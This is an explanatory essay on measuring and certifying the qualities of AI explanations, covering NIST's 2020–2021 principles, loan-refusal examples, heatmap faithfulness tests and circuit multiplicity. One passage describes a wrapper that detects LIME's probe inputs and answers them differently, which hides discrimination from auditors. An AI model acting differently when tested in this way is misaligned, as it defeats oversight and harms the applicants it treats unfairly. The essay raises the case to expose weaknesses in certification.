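# Measuring the qualities of AI explanations, and the risks of certifying AI systems by them

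## From a quality of an explanation to a certificate

Explainable AI is research on how to give people reasons or evidence for what an AI system does. Interest in it has grown as lenders, doctors and courts have adopted software that nobody can understand just by reading its code. A loan applicant may want to know why a bank's program turned them down, and a physician may want to know what in a scan led a program to suggest cancer.

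People who work on AI explanations mostly agree that a good one is understandable to the person who receives it and accurate about how the system works, but they disagree about whether those qualities can be measured. In 2020 an industry association told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, that such attributes "are not quantifiable", and that certifying products by them too early could create misplaced confidence. Getting from a quality of an explanation to a certificate on a product takes several separate decisions, and the association could be right about some of them and wrong about others.

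### One refusal, explained three ways

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an invented loan applicant. In the bank's program, her overdue payments add 3 points to her risk of default, and lenders' many recent inquiries into her credit file add 2.5. Her short credit history and her use of most of her credit limit add nothing separately, but 4 points when they occur together, which brings her total to 9.5. (A point is a unit of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment.) Suppose, to complete the example, that the bank refuses anyone above 6.

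If the program is that short, the bank can show it to her as the explanation. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call such a model self-interpretable in the NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and give decision trees and regression formulas as common examples. Some researchers hold that readable models must make more mistakes than opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this and would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only when no readable one does as well. But nobody knows how to build a readable version of the large language models behind today's chatbots, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*.

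Now suppose the bank cannot read its own program and can only feed it applications and see the outputs. Separate software can still compute a feature attribution, a number for each part of the input that represents its contribution to the output. A common method uses the Shapley value from game theory. The software starts from a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, here someone with none of the four marks. It adds the marks one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Overdue payments add 3 in every order. Heavy borrowing adds 4 if the short history is already present and 0 if it is not, which averages to 2.

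| Mark against the applicant | Points in the program | Share in the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 4, only with heavy borrowing | 2 |
| Heavy borrowing | 4, only with a short history | 2 |

The applicant usually gets a written reason, such as "We refused your application because of overdue payments and too many recent inquiries." The bank can produce that sentence from the top two rows of the table. A loan officer could also write it, or a text generator trained on reasons other people wrote, and in those cases it may have no connection with the program's arithmetic. Human authorship doesn't guarantee that a reason is accurate, either. In the psychological experiments that Phillips and colleagues review, people readily gave reasons for choices they had never made.

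### Qualities that come apart

Four terms should be kept separate. Meaningfulness is the degree to which the intended audience understands an explanation. Explanation accuracy is the degree to which an explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. Decision accuracy is how often the system's outputs are correct, regardless of how they are explained. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems.

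Any one of these can occur without the others. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses a woman who would have repaid, and tells her it was because she applied on a Tuesday. She understands this explanation, but it is false and she doesn't believe it. If the bank instead writes that her "exposure profile exceeds risk-adjusted tolerance", a made-up phrase, she may be convinced without understanding it. If it sends her the program's source code, the explanation is true but she can't use it. If she had been certain to default, the refusal would have been right even if the only explanation were a meaningless error code.

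People confuse accuracy and plausibility more often than any other two qualities of an explanation. Researchers usually call accuracy "faithfulness", though some call it "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy". These terms were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that the two qualities need separate definitions and separate tests. They complained that many authors confused the two or never said which one they were testing. They worried about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation of the program's reasoning, which would do more harm than an unconvincing one.

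Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded from this distinction that a panel that rates explanations is measuring plausibility. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and shares their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

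### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

Electrical resistance is an example of a quality that can be measured well. It is the voltage across a component divided by the current through it, and its unit is the ohm. Laboratories can check their meters against reference resistors, so if two laboratories disagree, they can find out whose meter is off. A factory that sells 100-ohm resistors with a tolerance of 5% passes a resistor if its reading is between 95 and 105 ohms.

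Certifying an attribute of a resistor or an explanation takes five steps. Someone has to define the attribute, choose a measurable proxy for it, fix a test procedure, set a pass mark, and attest to the result. For resistors, physics and long-standing agreement have settled the first three steps.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, draw a similar contrast between a person's height and their socioeconomic status. Even measuring height requires some decisions, such as whether to include shoes, but repeated readings with a good ruler converge on a true value. Nobody can observe socioeconomic status, so researchers infer it from things such as income and education. The qualities of explanations seem much more like socioeconomic status than height.

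Social scientists measure such things anyway, and they judge any metric by its reliability and validity. A metric is reliable if it gives the same result again for the same input. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Some US health programmes looked for the patients with the greatest needs by predicting whose care would cost most. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of other patients with the same needs, and the programmes overlooked many of them.

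The bank's letter lists overdue payments and inquiries. If the applicant pays what is overdue, her total falls to 6.5. If the inquiries are removed from her file instead, it falls to 7. The bank refuses her in both cases. If she had paid down her credit cards, her total would have fallen to 5.5 and she would have her loan, but the letter does not mention the cards. If the bank had the card balance wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

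The letter is accurate if it claims to list the marks with the largest shares of the total, but not if it claims to list the marks that matter most to change. The whole program is visible in this example, so better tools for looking inside it would not determine whether the letter is accurate. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because one can check an explanation only against a definite claim, and a list of factors does not specify what it claims about them. They also do not think that "what would change the outcome" can simply replace the shares. If a penalty applies when *either* of two marks is present, and both are, removing one changes nothing, so that test would give neither mark any weight.

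*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating debates about what a quality means from debates about test design, partly so that non-engineers can join in. Explainability researchers have mostly skipped the debates about meaning. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By its count, 56% of the papers claimed to have tested faithfulness, while 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

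**Proxy.** Even with a definition in hand, one needs something to count. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when one takes away the factors that an explanation lists, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those factors, and a small drop is good. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and the refused applicant is a case in point:

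| Factors the letter lists | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Overdue payments, heavy borrowing | 7 | 6.5 |

An auditor who uses comprehensiveness will prefer the letter about borrowing, and one who uses sufficiency will prefer the letter about inquiries.

A proxy can also fail entirely to measure its target. A test of whether explanations help people do a task, for example, can have some validity for usefulness and none for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the program is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool because they would learn to distrust the program's answer when punctuation was highlighted, even though every explanation would be false.

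**Procedure.** Every test has settings, some of them nearly arbitrary. The Shapley shares above, for example, depend on the reference applicant. If we instead use another approvable applicant, who borrows heavily but has a long credit history, heavy borrowing gets a share of 0, since the two applicants do not differ in it, and the short history gets the full 4. The letter would then list short history and overdue payments, even though the applicant, the program and the method have not changed. This is a failure of reliability unless somebody can justify one reference over the other. Shanklin and colleagues think this is often possible, because a letter about why the bank said no should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified.

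**Pass mark.** Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They ask for a way to judge when a method is faithful enough to be useful, but they don't set a threshold. A waterworks can calculate the pressure a pipe must withstand from the pressure in its mains. It is hard to see how to derive a comparable figure for explanations without studying what refused applicants do with their letters.

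**Attestation.** A true statement can still mislead its readers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is no help. Similarly, a borrower could easily take a mark for accurate explanations to mean that the bank's decisions are right. Results also become outdated, because banks retrain their models, and Wallach and colleagues insist that people must re-examine validity whenever they use a metric in a new context.

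Measurement is still possible despite these problems. Explanations have no standard unit, as electrical resistance has the ohm, but the international vocabulary for testing, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), allows a laboratory to report results by comparison with agreed references instead of in units. The difficulty is agreeing on those references.

### Who vouches for what

That vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. They define conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. These requirements are often set out in a standard, a document that interested parties agree on and a recognised body approves, but the standard itself is not evidence that any product meets them.

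Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards that set a level of performance over standards that prescribe a design. For example, a standard for pipes would specify the pressure a pipe must bear rather than the thickness of its copper. For loan letters, a performance standard might require that most refused applicants can say afterwards what counted against them, while a design standard might require Shapley values. The design standard is tempting because it is far easier to check.

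A declaration is the bank's own statement that its letters meet the standard. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable where failures do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with them. A certification is the same statement made by a body independent of both the bank and its customers. Companies sometimes speak of "self-certification", a term that the International Accreditation Forum rejected in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017).

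In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. ISO only writes standards and does not certify anyone, so a claim to be "certified by ISO" is always false.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers the thing on sale, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself. Buyers confuse the two often enough that ISO and the Forum issued a joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. It states that certification to ISO 9001, the best-known quality-management standard, does not mean that the organisation's product is certified or superior. The equivalent for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO describes as setting requirements for an AI management system within an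 organisation. A bank could be certified to that standard by an accredited certifier and still send its refused applicant a letter that leaves out her credit cards.

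## The 2020 dispute over NIST's principles of explainable AI

In August 2020, NIST published a draft of its report on explainable AI and invited comments, thirteen months before the final version. In the draft, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proposed four principles. A system should give evidence or reasons for all its outputs ("explanation"). Individual users should be able to understand those reasons ("meaningful"), and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it has enough confidence in its answer ("knowledge limits").

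The explanation principle is easy to satisfy because it sets no standard of quality. A bank that sent the same false sentence to every applicant it refused would meet it. The knowledge limits principle covers when a system should decline to answer. For example, a bird-identification program given a photo of an apple should report that it found no bird.

NIST does not regulate AI, but a presidential order in February 2019 directed it to plan for technical standards reflecting federal priorities such as public trust in AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020). The draft's introduction, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, gives two motives for the work: some laws already required reasons for automated decisions, and people who got no reasons might distrust AI and be slow to adopt it.

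Phillips and his co-authors did not think the draft provided a test of explainability. When NIST announced it, Phillips said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

### What ITI claimed

NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than 50 submissions. The phrase "not quantifiable" comes from the Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2020), a trade association for technology companies, many of which develop or use AI.

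ITI worried that policymakers would turn the principles into a requirement that every AI system be explainable. Its members would then have had to pay for explanations and for tests of them. They might also have had to reveal how commercially sensitive models work, or withdraw products they could not explain. These commercial interests are a good reason to check ITI's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. ITI also called the principles "a positive step" and agreed that a mortgage applicant should get an explanation, though it saw no need for one from an app that turns profile pictures into Renaissance portraits.

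ITI claimed in a single paragraph that the attributes "are not quantifiable" and that nobody had rigorously vetted them as reliable enough for testing or certification. It added that using them for those purposes anyway would raise the risk of "a misplaced sense of confidence in a product". The claim about measurement and the claim about confidence could each be true without the other, because buyers can trust a certificate too much even if it is based on an excellent metric, and a certificate based on a poor metric does little harm if everybody ignores it.

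The claim about measurement combines two claims that don't fit together well, and the fairest reading is that ITI meant no adequate measure existed yet. If nobody could ever quantify these attributes, certifying products by them would always be a mistake. But ITI asked only that nobody do it "prematurely", and it wanted NIST to say that it did not intend such use "at this time". Elsewhere in the letter, ITI called meaningfulness merely "difficult to measure" and suggested additions to the draft that would help companies measure it. It also asked NIST to consider explaining how a company could demonstrate that a system meets the principles.

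### Meaningful to whom?

ITI supported its doubts about meaningfulness by asking to whom an explanation should be meaningful, which protocol a tester should use, what to ask the human judges and how to check those questions, how to sample the audience, and what to do when people disagree.

Suppose the bank surveys 100 of the applicants it has refused. Of these, 80 say they understood the letter, 55 can name the reasons in it a week later, and 10 know what change would have got them the loan. The bank could report the letter's meaningfulness as 80%, 55% or 10%. Someone has to decide which figure measures meaningfulness, and a bank that decides for itself will be tempted to choose 80%.

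Survey researchers have ways to deal with most of ITI's list, and ITI's own footnotes include part of an answer to the question about disagreement. In a passage about training data, ITI cited a paper that uses Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of how far human judges agree. To calculate it, one divides the disagreement among the judges by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. The statistic is less helpful when the disagreement reflects real differences between groups of readers. For example, an accountant may understand a letter that baffles a first-time borrower, and then the tester should report a separate result for each group.

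ITI also wanted NIST to call its four items "attributes" instead of "principles". It argued that policymakers around the world treat principles as settled, while the understanding of explainability was still changing. This seems reasonable. But its suggestion to rename explanation accuracy "explanation quality" would have blurred the difference between accuracy and plausibility. The draft's term at least makes it obvious that somebody has to check the explanation against the system.

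### Engineering controls instead

ITI used the phrase "misplaced sense of confidence" a second time in its letter, about explanations themselves rather than certificates. People can learn from an explanation why a system did something, but not whether the system was right, so they may trust a bad system because it provides explanations. ITI thought engineering controls and standards for safety, security, reliability and performance could be a better basis for confidence.

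The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, made a similar argument by comparing two weather programs, one that predicts rain correctly nine times out of ten but gives no explanation, and another that is right seven times out of ten and lists the factors it used. Most people would presumably use the first to plan a picnic.

But unlike a picnicker who relied on a weather forecast, a refused borrower never learns whether the prediction about her was right. She may also want to correct an error in her file or appeal, and evidence that the bank's program is right 90% of the time does not help her do either. Engineering controls can replace explanations where people only want assurance that a system works, which is probably the case for many of the low-risk products ITI had in mind. They are a poor substitute in lending, and ITI did not propose them as one. It recommended telling rejected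 loan applicants which inputs would have had to change for the bank to approve the loan.

### Commenters who wanted more measurement

Several other commenters complained that the draft contained too little about measurement. The AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, the US branch of the engineers' association IEEE, had expected guidance on how to measure explanations against the principles (IEEE, 2020). It thought the four principles were ill-defined and overlapped, and recommended that NIST rewrite the section around measurement in practice.

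Business groups did not all agree with ITI either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) shared many of ITI's worries about burdens on companies, but it asked NIST to do more work so that organisations could measure meaningfulness. It also asked NIST to consider performance standards for deciding which accuracy metrics suit each context.

Burt and Hall (2020) made the best case for official metrics in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*. They worked at bnh.ai, a firm that advised companies on the legal and technical sides of AI, and had been talking to major lenders, which US law already required to give reasons for refusing credit. They reported that well-meaning companies feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation technique, only to learn that it was inaccurate or that regulators would not accept it. A firm like theirs stood to gain from new guidance, much as ITI's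 members stood to lose from new requirements. But they make a strong point that if NIST waits for a perfect metric, lenders have to choose a technique without guidance in the meantime.

They described three checks that they used in their own work:

- **Simulated data.** The tester invents applicants and decides in advance what makes them default, for example overdue payments and nothing else. The tester then trains a model on these applicants and sees whether the explanation technique names overdue payments.
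- **Known explanations.** The tester compares the technique's output with explanations from an older, more transparent model of the same problem.
- **Stability.** The tester makes a small change to the data or the model and sees whether the explanations change a lot. Burt and Hall found instability to be one of the commonest faults in explanation techniques, though they made an exception for Shapley values.

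All three checks produce numbers, which counts against the literal claim that explanation accuracy is not quantifiable, but each has limits. A model trained on simulated data may learn a different rule from the one the tester planted, in which case an accurate explanation will look wrong. A new model may differ from the old one for good reasons. Stability is a test of reliability, not validity, since a technique that gave overdue payments as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable. A lender could use the checks to reject bad techniques, but a technique's passing them would not show that a particular letter is accurate.

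### A model with 175 billion weights

Google (2020) argued that the principles conflict with one another. Its example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People could not understand an explanation that correctly reflected how all the weights interact, and computing one for every output would be impractical. An explanation that people can understand often has to simplify or use an analogy, so it might fail a literal reading of the accuracy principle. Google suggested that a general description of a system's design, limits and proper uses could sometimes serve people better than an explanation of each output.

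This problem is real, but it is mostly about completeness. "Your overdue payments added 3 points to your risk" is short, understandable and accurate, though it leaves out most of the bank's calculation. The final NIST report gives the example of a weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The alert doesn't explain why forecasters expect a tornado, so it would score lower on some metrics, but a longer alert would be worse. Anyone who measures accuracy therefore has to decide how much an explanation may leave out. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a civil-liberties group, asked NIST to discuss whether there are practical thresholds for accuracy and interpretability. With a model like GPT-3, it is also hard to know whether a short statement about its workings is true at all.

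Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, doubted that researchers could settle questions about the accuracy of explanations, even for small models. When two factors tend to occur together, as a short credit history and heavy borrowing might, a statistical model can attribute the outcome to either. A slight change in how often they coincide can then change which one looks important. They also expected accurate explanations of inaccurate systems to cause overconfidence, a concern similar to ITI's.

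Microsoft (2020) took a position between these camps. It called universal metrics "impractical" because situations and audiences differ so much, but accepted that a metric could work within a very narrow context. It also wanted more research on measurement. I think this was the most accurate prediction in the comments, since NIST's final text adopts much the same view.

A few commenters strongly criticized the whole draft. Hoffman (2020), a psychologist, called each of the four principles "a myth" in a short email, *NIST Draft on Explainability*. The final report cites Hoffman's scale for measuring satisfaction with explanations. Rudin (2020), who advocates readable models, found the draft "seriously problematic".

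### What NIST changed

Phillips and colleagues published the final report in September 2021. They kept the four principles and the word "principles", but they reworded every definition:

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons for all outputs | Reasons for outputs, processes or both |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand it | The intended consumers can understand it |
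| Explanation accuracy | Reflects the process that generated the output | Reflects the reason for the output, the process, or both |
| Knowledge limits | Operates under design conditions *or* with sufficient confidence | Operates under design conditions *and* with sufficient confidence |

Three of the changes make the principles easier to meet, and only the knowledge limits principle became stricter. A bank no longer has to explain every output, and it can write its explanations for refused applicants as a group. The new "or" in the explanation accuracy principle seems to let a developer describe the process in general without giving the reason for a particular output, which is close to what Google wanted.

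ITI got much of what it asked for on scope. In the final report, NIST acknowledges that not all AI systems may need explanations. ITI and the Chamber had both objected to a sentence in which the explanation principle "obligates" systems to supply reasons, and NIST removed the word. It also removed a passage about the public placing the burden of societal goals on manufacturers and programmers. NIST credits a workshop and the public comments in general, so we can't tell which letter led to which edit.

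ITI had much less success on measurement. The final report does not state that the principles are unsuitable for testing or certification. The draft's introduction had presented them as a way to organise existing work and guide research. The final version says that they "provide a structure to begin measuring components of explanations" and that structured measurement is essential for progress. It adds that NIST is a metrology institute, and that the principles are therefore "a roadmap for future measurement and evaluation activities". Phillips and colleagues evidently took the lack of good metrics as a reason to work on them.

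NIST's report acknowledges that researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy, although decision accuracy had standard measures. It calls measuring meaningfulness "an area of ongoing work". The report surveys many attempts, including user studies and tests that delete parts of an image, without endorsing any of them or setting a pass mark, and warns that accuracy metrics "may not be universal or absolute". It leaves out the evaluation of knowledge limits because NIST knew of so little work on it. In 2021, a certifier applying all four principles would have had competing methods for measuring meaningfulness and explanation accuracy, but almost none for knowledge limits.

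According to the final report, the principles also "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment". This should worry anyone who wants to certify products, because a product certificate is mostly useful to people who deal with a system in use.

The authors review research by Slack and colleagues that shows how a company could cheat. A popular technique called LIME explains a model's decision by running the model on many slightly altered versions of the input. Slack and colleagues built a wrapper that detects these artificial inputs and produces different outputs for them. A lender could use such a wrapper to discriminate against real applicants while treating the invented ones fairly, and the explanations would show no sign of discrimination. So a metric that works when nobody is trying to cheat may fail once a certificate depends on it, and a certifier would need access to more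 than the system's outputs.

### People as the benchmark

Phillips and colleagues also asked whether humans meet the four principles. They concluded that people's explanations of their own judgements and decisions are "largely unreliable".

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cites evidence on accuracy that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, and that they are wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone. On meaningfulness, it cites research finding that most of the ways forensic scientists present evidence mislead or confuse jurors. Having to explain a decision can also make it worse. People are poor at judging outright whether someone is lying, and they can do better on indirect tasks that don't ask for that judgement. People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They estimate their own ability badly, but their confidence in a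 particular answer is some guide to whether it is right.

The draft presents these findings as a benchmark for AI, but commenters drew opposite lessons from them. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the human benchmark was too low, and that AI systems should meet a "significantly higher standard" because developers have more control over them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted people as a comparison group but feared that NIST would end up with a threshold too high for people themselves to reach.

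IEEE-USA objected that the draft's literature review was one-sided, because it left out research in which people explain their decisions accurately, in certain contexts and when they follow certain practices. Haga and Vickers suggested a comparison with people whose job is to explain complicated things, such as teachers and journalists. They also noted that the draft had no operational metric for comparing a person with a machine. The final report doesn't have one either, so a certifier can't yet use "as good as a human" as a pass mark.

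The human evidence undermines the idea that explanation accuracy cannot be quantified. In the experiments on choices people never made, researchers let someone choose between two items, secretly swap them, and then ask why the person chose the item they had actually rejected. Because the researchers know which item each person chose, they can count how many people defend the wrong one. Burt and Hall's simulated data works in much the same way. Both methods measure accuracy by creating a situation in which the tester already knows part of the answer, and neither establishes how well the results apply to ordinary decisions.

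### NIST's later guidance

When the final report came out, NIST had already begun to collect information for a broader framework on AI risks, which it published in January 2023 as the *AI Risk Management Framework*. The voluntary framework lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It separates explainability, which concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, from interpretability, which concerns what its output means in context. Organisations that use the framework are supposed to explain their models, choose their own measures, and document any characteristics they cannot or will not measure.

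In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Among many other actions, it suggests that developers apply explanation techniques and record the results. The techniques include changing a prompt to see how the output changes, and removing words from the input. Neither document requires a particular metric or minimum score for explanations. A bank could follow both and still have to decide whether it is enough for 80%, 55% or 10% of its applicants to understand the letter.

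## Accuracy scores for image heatmaps

Much of the research on measuring explanation accuracy concerns image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and give a probability for each of a list of labels such as "goldfish". The usual explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, a feature attribution that gives every pixel a number and shows the pixels with the highest numbers in red.

The obvious way to check a heatmap is to see whether the red area covers the object in the image, such as a goldfish. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected that this only compares the heatmap with a person's idea of what matters, so it measures plausibility rather than accuracy. If a classifier recognised cows by the grass around them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the grass and score badly against a hand-drawn outline of the cow.

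### The deletion test

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed checking heatmaps against the classifier itself. Their deletion test, a variant of one that Bach and colleagues had outlined in 2015, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest number in the heatmap to the lowest.
2. Remove the top-ranked pixels and run the classifier on the altered picture.
3. Record the new probability of the original label, and repeat until no pixels are left.
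4. Reduce the resulting curve to one number.

If the heatmap has found the pixels that the classifier relied on, the probability should drop early. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a picture shows a goldfish, and we test two heatmaps of it by removing a quarter of the pixels at a time:

| Pixels removed | Probability, heatmap 1 | Probability, heatmap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
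| 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A common summary is the area over the curve, for which Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give this formula:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $f(x^{(0)})$ is the probability for the intact picture, $f(x^{(k)})$ the probability after $k$ removals, and $L$ the number of removals. The tester then averages the result over many pictures. Heatmap 1 scores (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.56, and heatmap 2 scores 0.30, so heatmap 1 is better. Other researchers use the area under the curve, where lower is better. If we approximate that area by averaging the five probabilities, heatmap 1 scores 0.34 and heatmap 2 scores 0.60.

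In the insertion test, the tester instead starts with an empty picture and adds the top-ranked pixels first. A quick rise in the probability gives the heatmap a good score.

A classifier can't accept a picture with holes in it, so a tester who "removes" a pixel must choose something to replace it with. Petsiuk and colleagues worried that a classifier might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon, so they started the insertion test with a blurred version of the picture. This also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify what was in a small blurred region. Both choices are reasonable, but the two tests therefore represent missing pixels differently.

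An unfamiliar fill can also produce meaningless results. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) covered part of the farmland in an aerial image with a black rectangle. The classifier's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99, although the hidden fields seem unlikely to have been evidence against farmland. The classifier had probably never seen a black rectangle in training, and classifiers are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data.

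The best-scoring explanation method can also depend on whether deletion or insertion is used. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), heatmaps concentrated on a small area tend to score better on deletion, and more spread-out heatmaps on insertion. The paper uses this to explain why its own method leads on deletion while RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, scores so well on insertion.

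### When either feature is enough

These choices would matter less if testers had a correct heatmap to compare their results with. There may not be one, even for a very small program that outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is present, and 0 otherwise. Our input has both features, and we want to know how much A contributed.

- If we remove A, the output stays at 1 because B is still there. A's contribution is 0.
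- If we add A to an empty input, the output goes from 0 to 1. A's contribution is 1.
- A's Shapley value is 1/2, because A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second.

All three numbers correctly describe the program. The 0 means that A was not necessary, the 1 means that A would have been enough without B, and the 1/2 is a fair way to split the credit. But adding A never changes the output by 1/2, so here, as in the loan letter, Shapley values don't predict the effect of a change.

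The deletion test doesn't tell us which of the three is right. Suppose the input also contains a feature C that the program ignores, and three explanations rank the features differently:

| Ranking | Outputs in deletion | Average (lower is better) | Outputs in insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| A, C, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
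| C, A, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

The deletion test gives the same score to the ranking A, C, B and to the ranking that puts C, the useless feature, at the top. Only the first could be defended, on the grounds that A was sufficient and B added nothing to it. The insertion test penalises putting C at the top, but it doesn't show whether an explanation identifies B as relevant.

Real pictures contain a lot of this redundancy. In another image that Klotz and colleagues tested, farmland covered so much of the scene that the classifier was still 64% confident after they removed the "most relevant" half of the pixels. A heatmap for such an image may score low more because of the image than because of a fault in the heatmap.

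Another common check is whether the attributions add up to the total change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among "several inequivalent ways" of measuring faithfulness and notes that some methods pass by construction. Shapley values are an example. Both sets of shares for the refused loan applicant would pass, although they differ on heavy borrowing.

### Rival explanations that fit equally well

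Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a more general argument. Let $o$ stand for everything we can observe and $z$ for something hidden that we want to know. A theory about the hidden thing is a rule $q(z \mid o)$ for how likely each value of $z$ is, given what we observe. Combining it with the observed frequencies $p(o)$ gives

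$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$$

If we sum this over all values of $z$, we get $p(o)$ back, whichever theory we started with. So every such theory fits the observations perfectly, and more observations of the same kind won't help us choose between them. One of their examples is an epidemic in which a thousand recorded cases could mean 2,000 infections of which doctors detected half, or 10,000 of which they detected a tenth.

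Mukundan and colleagues mostly have in mind claims about people, such as when an employer concludes from a hiring program's low score that an applicant lacks diligence. But the argument also applies to a program that a tester can only query. One version of the A-or-B program might look for A and check for B only if A is missing, while another always checks both. Both give the same output on every input, so no deletion test can tell them apart.

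They acknowledge that new kinds of evidence, or well-justified assumptions, can rule out some of the rivals. Access to a model's internals seems to be such evidence, since anyone who could read the code of those two programs would see the difference. But that access doesn't settle how much A contributed, just as seeing the bank's whole program didn't settle whether its letter was accurate. Mukundan and colleagues add that disclosing a hiring program's calculations would not show whether a low score indicates poor character.

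Neural networks are harder to read than ordinary code because training sets their weights and nobody writes down the steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to examine every possible part. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that each did the whole job perfectly alone. They could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps in an average of about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

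So complete access did not lead to a single explanation, even in a network with six hidden neurons. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, but fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks at once. They leave open whether having multiple explanations is a problem. Any explanation that works may satisfy an engineer who only wants to predict or control the network, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know how the network actually reached its output.

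Studies of larger models give mixed results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits that differed in structure but did the same thing, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, it may not matter much which circuit a company reports.

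In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found more serious disagreement. Mahale ran circuit-finding software on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with thousands of combinations of settings from published implementations, then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

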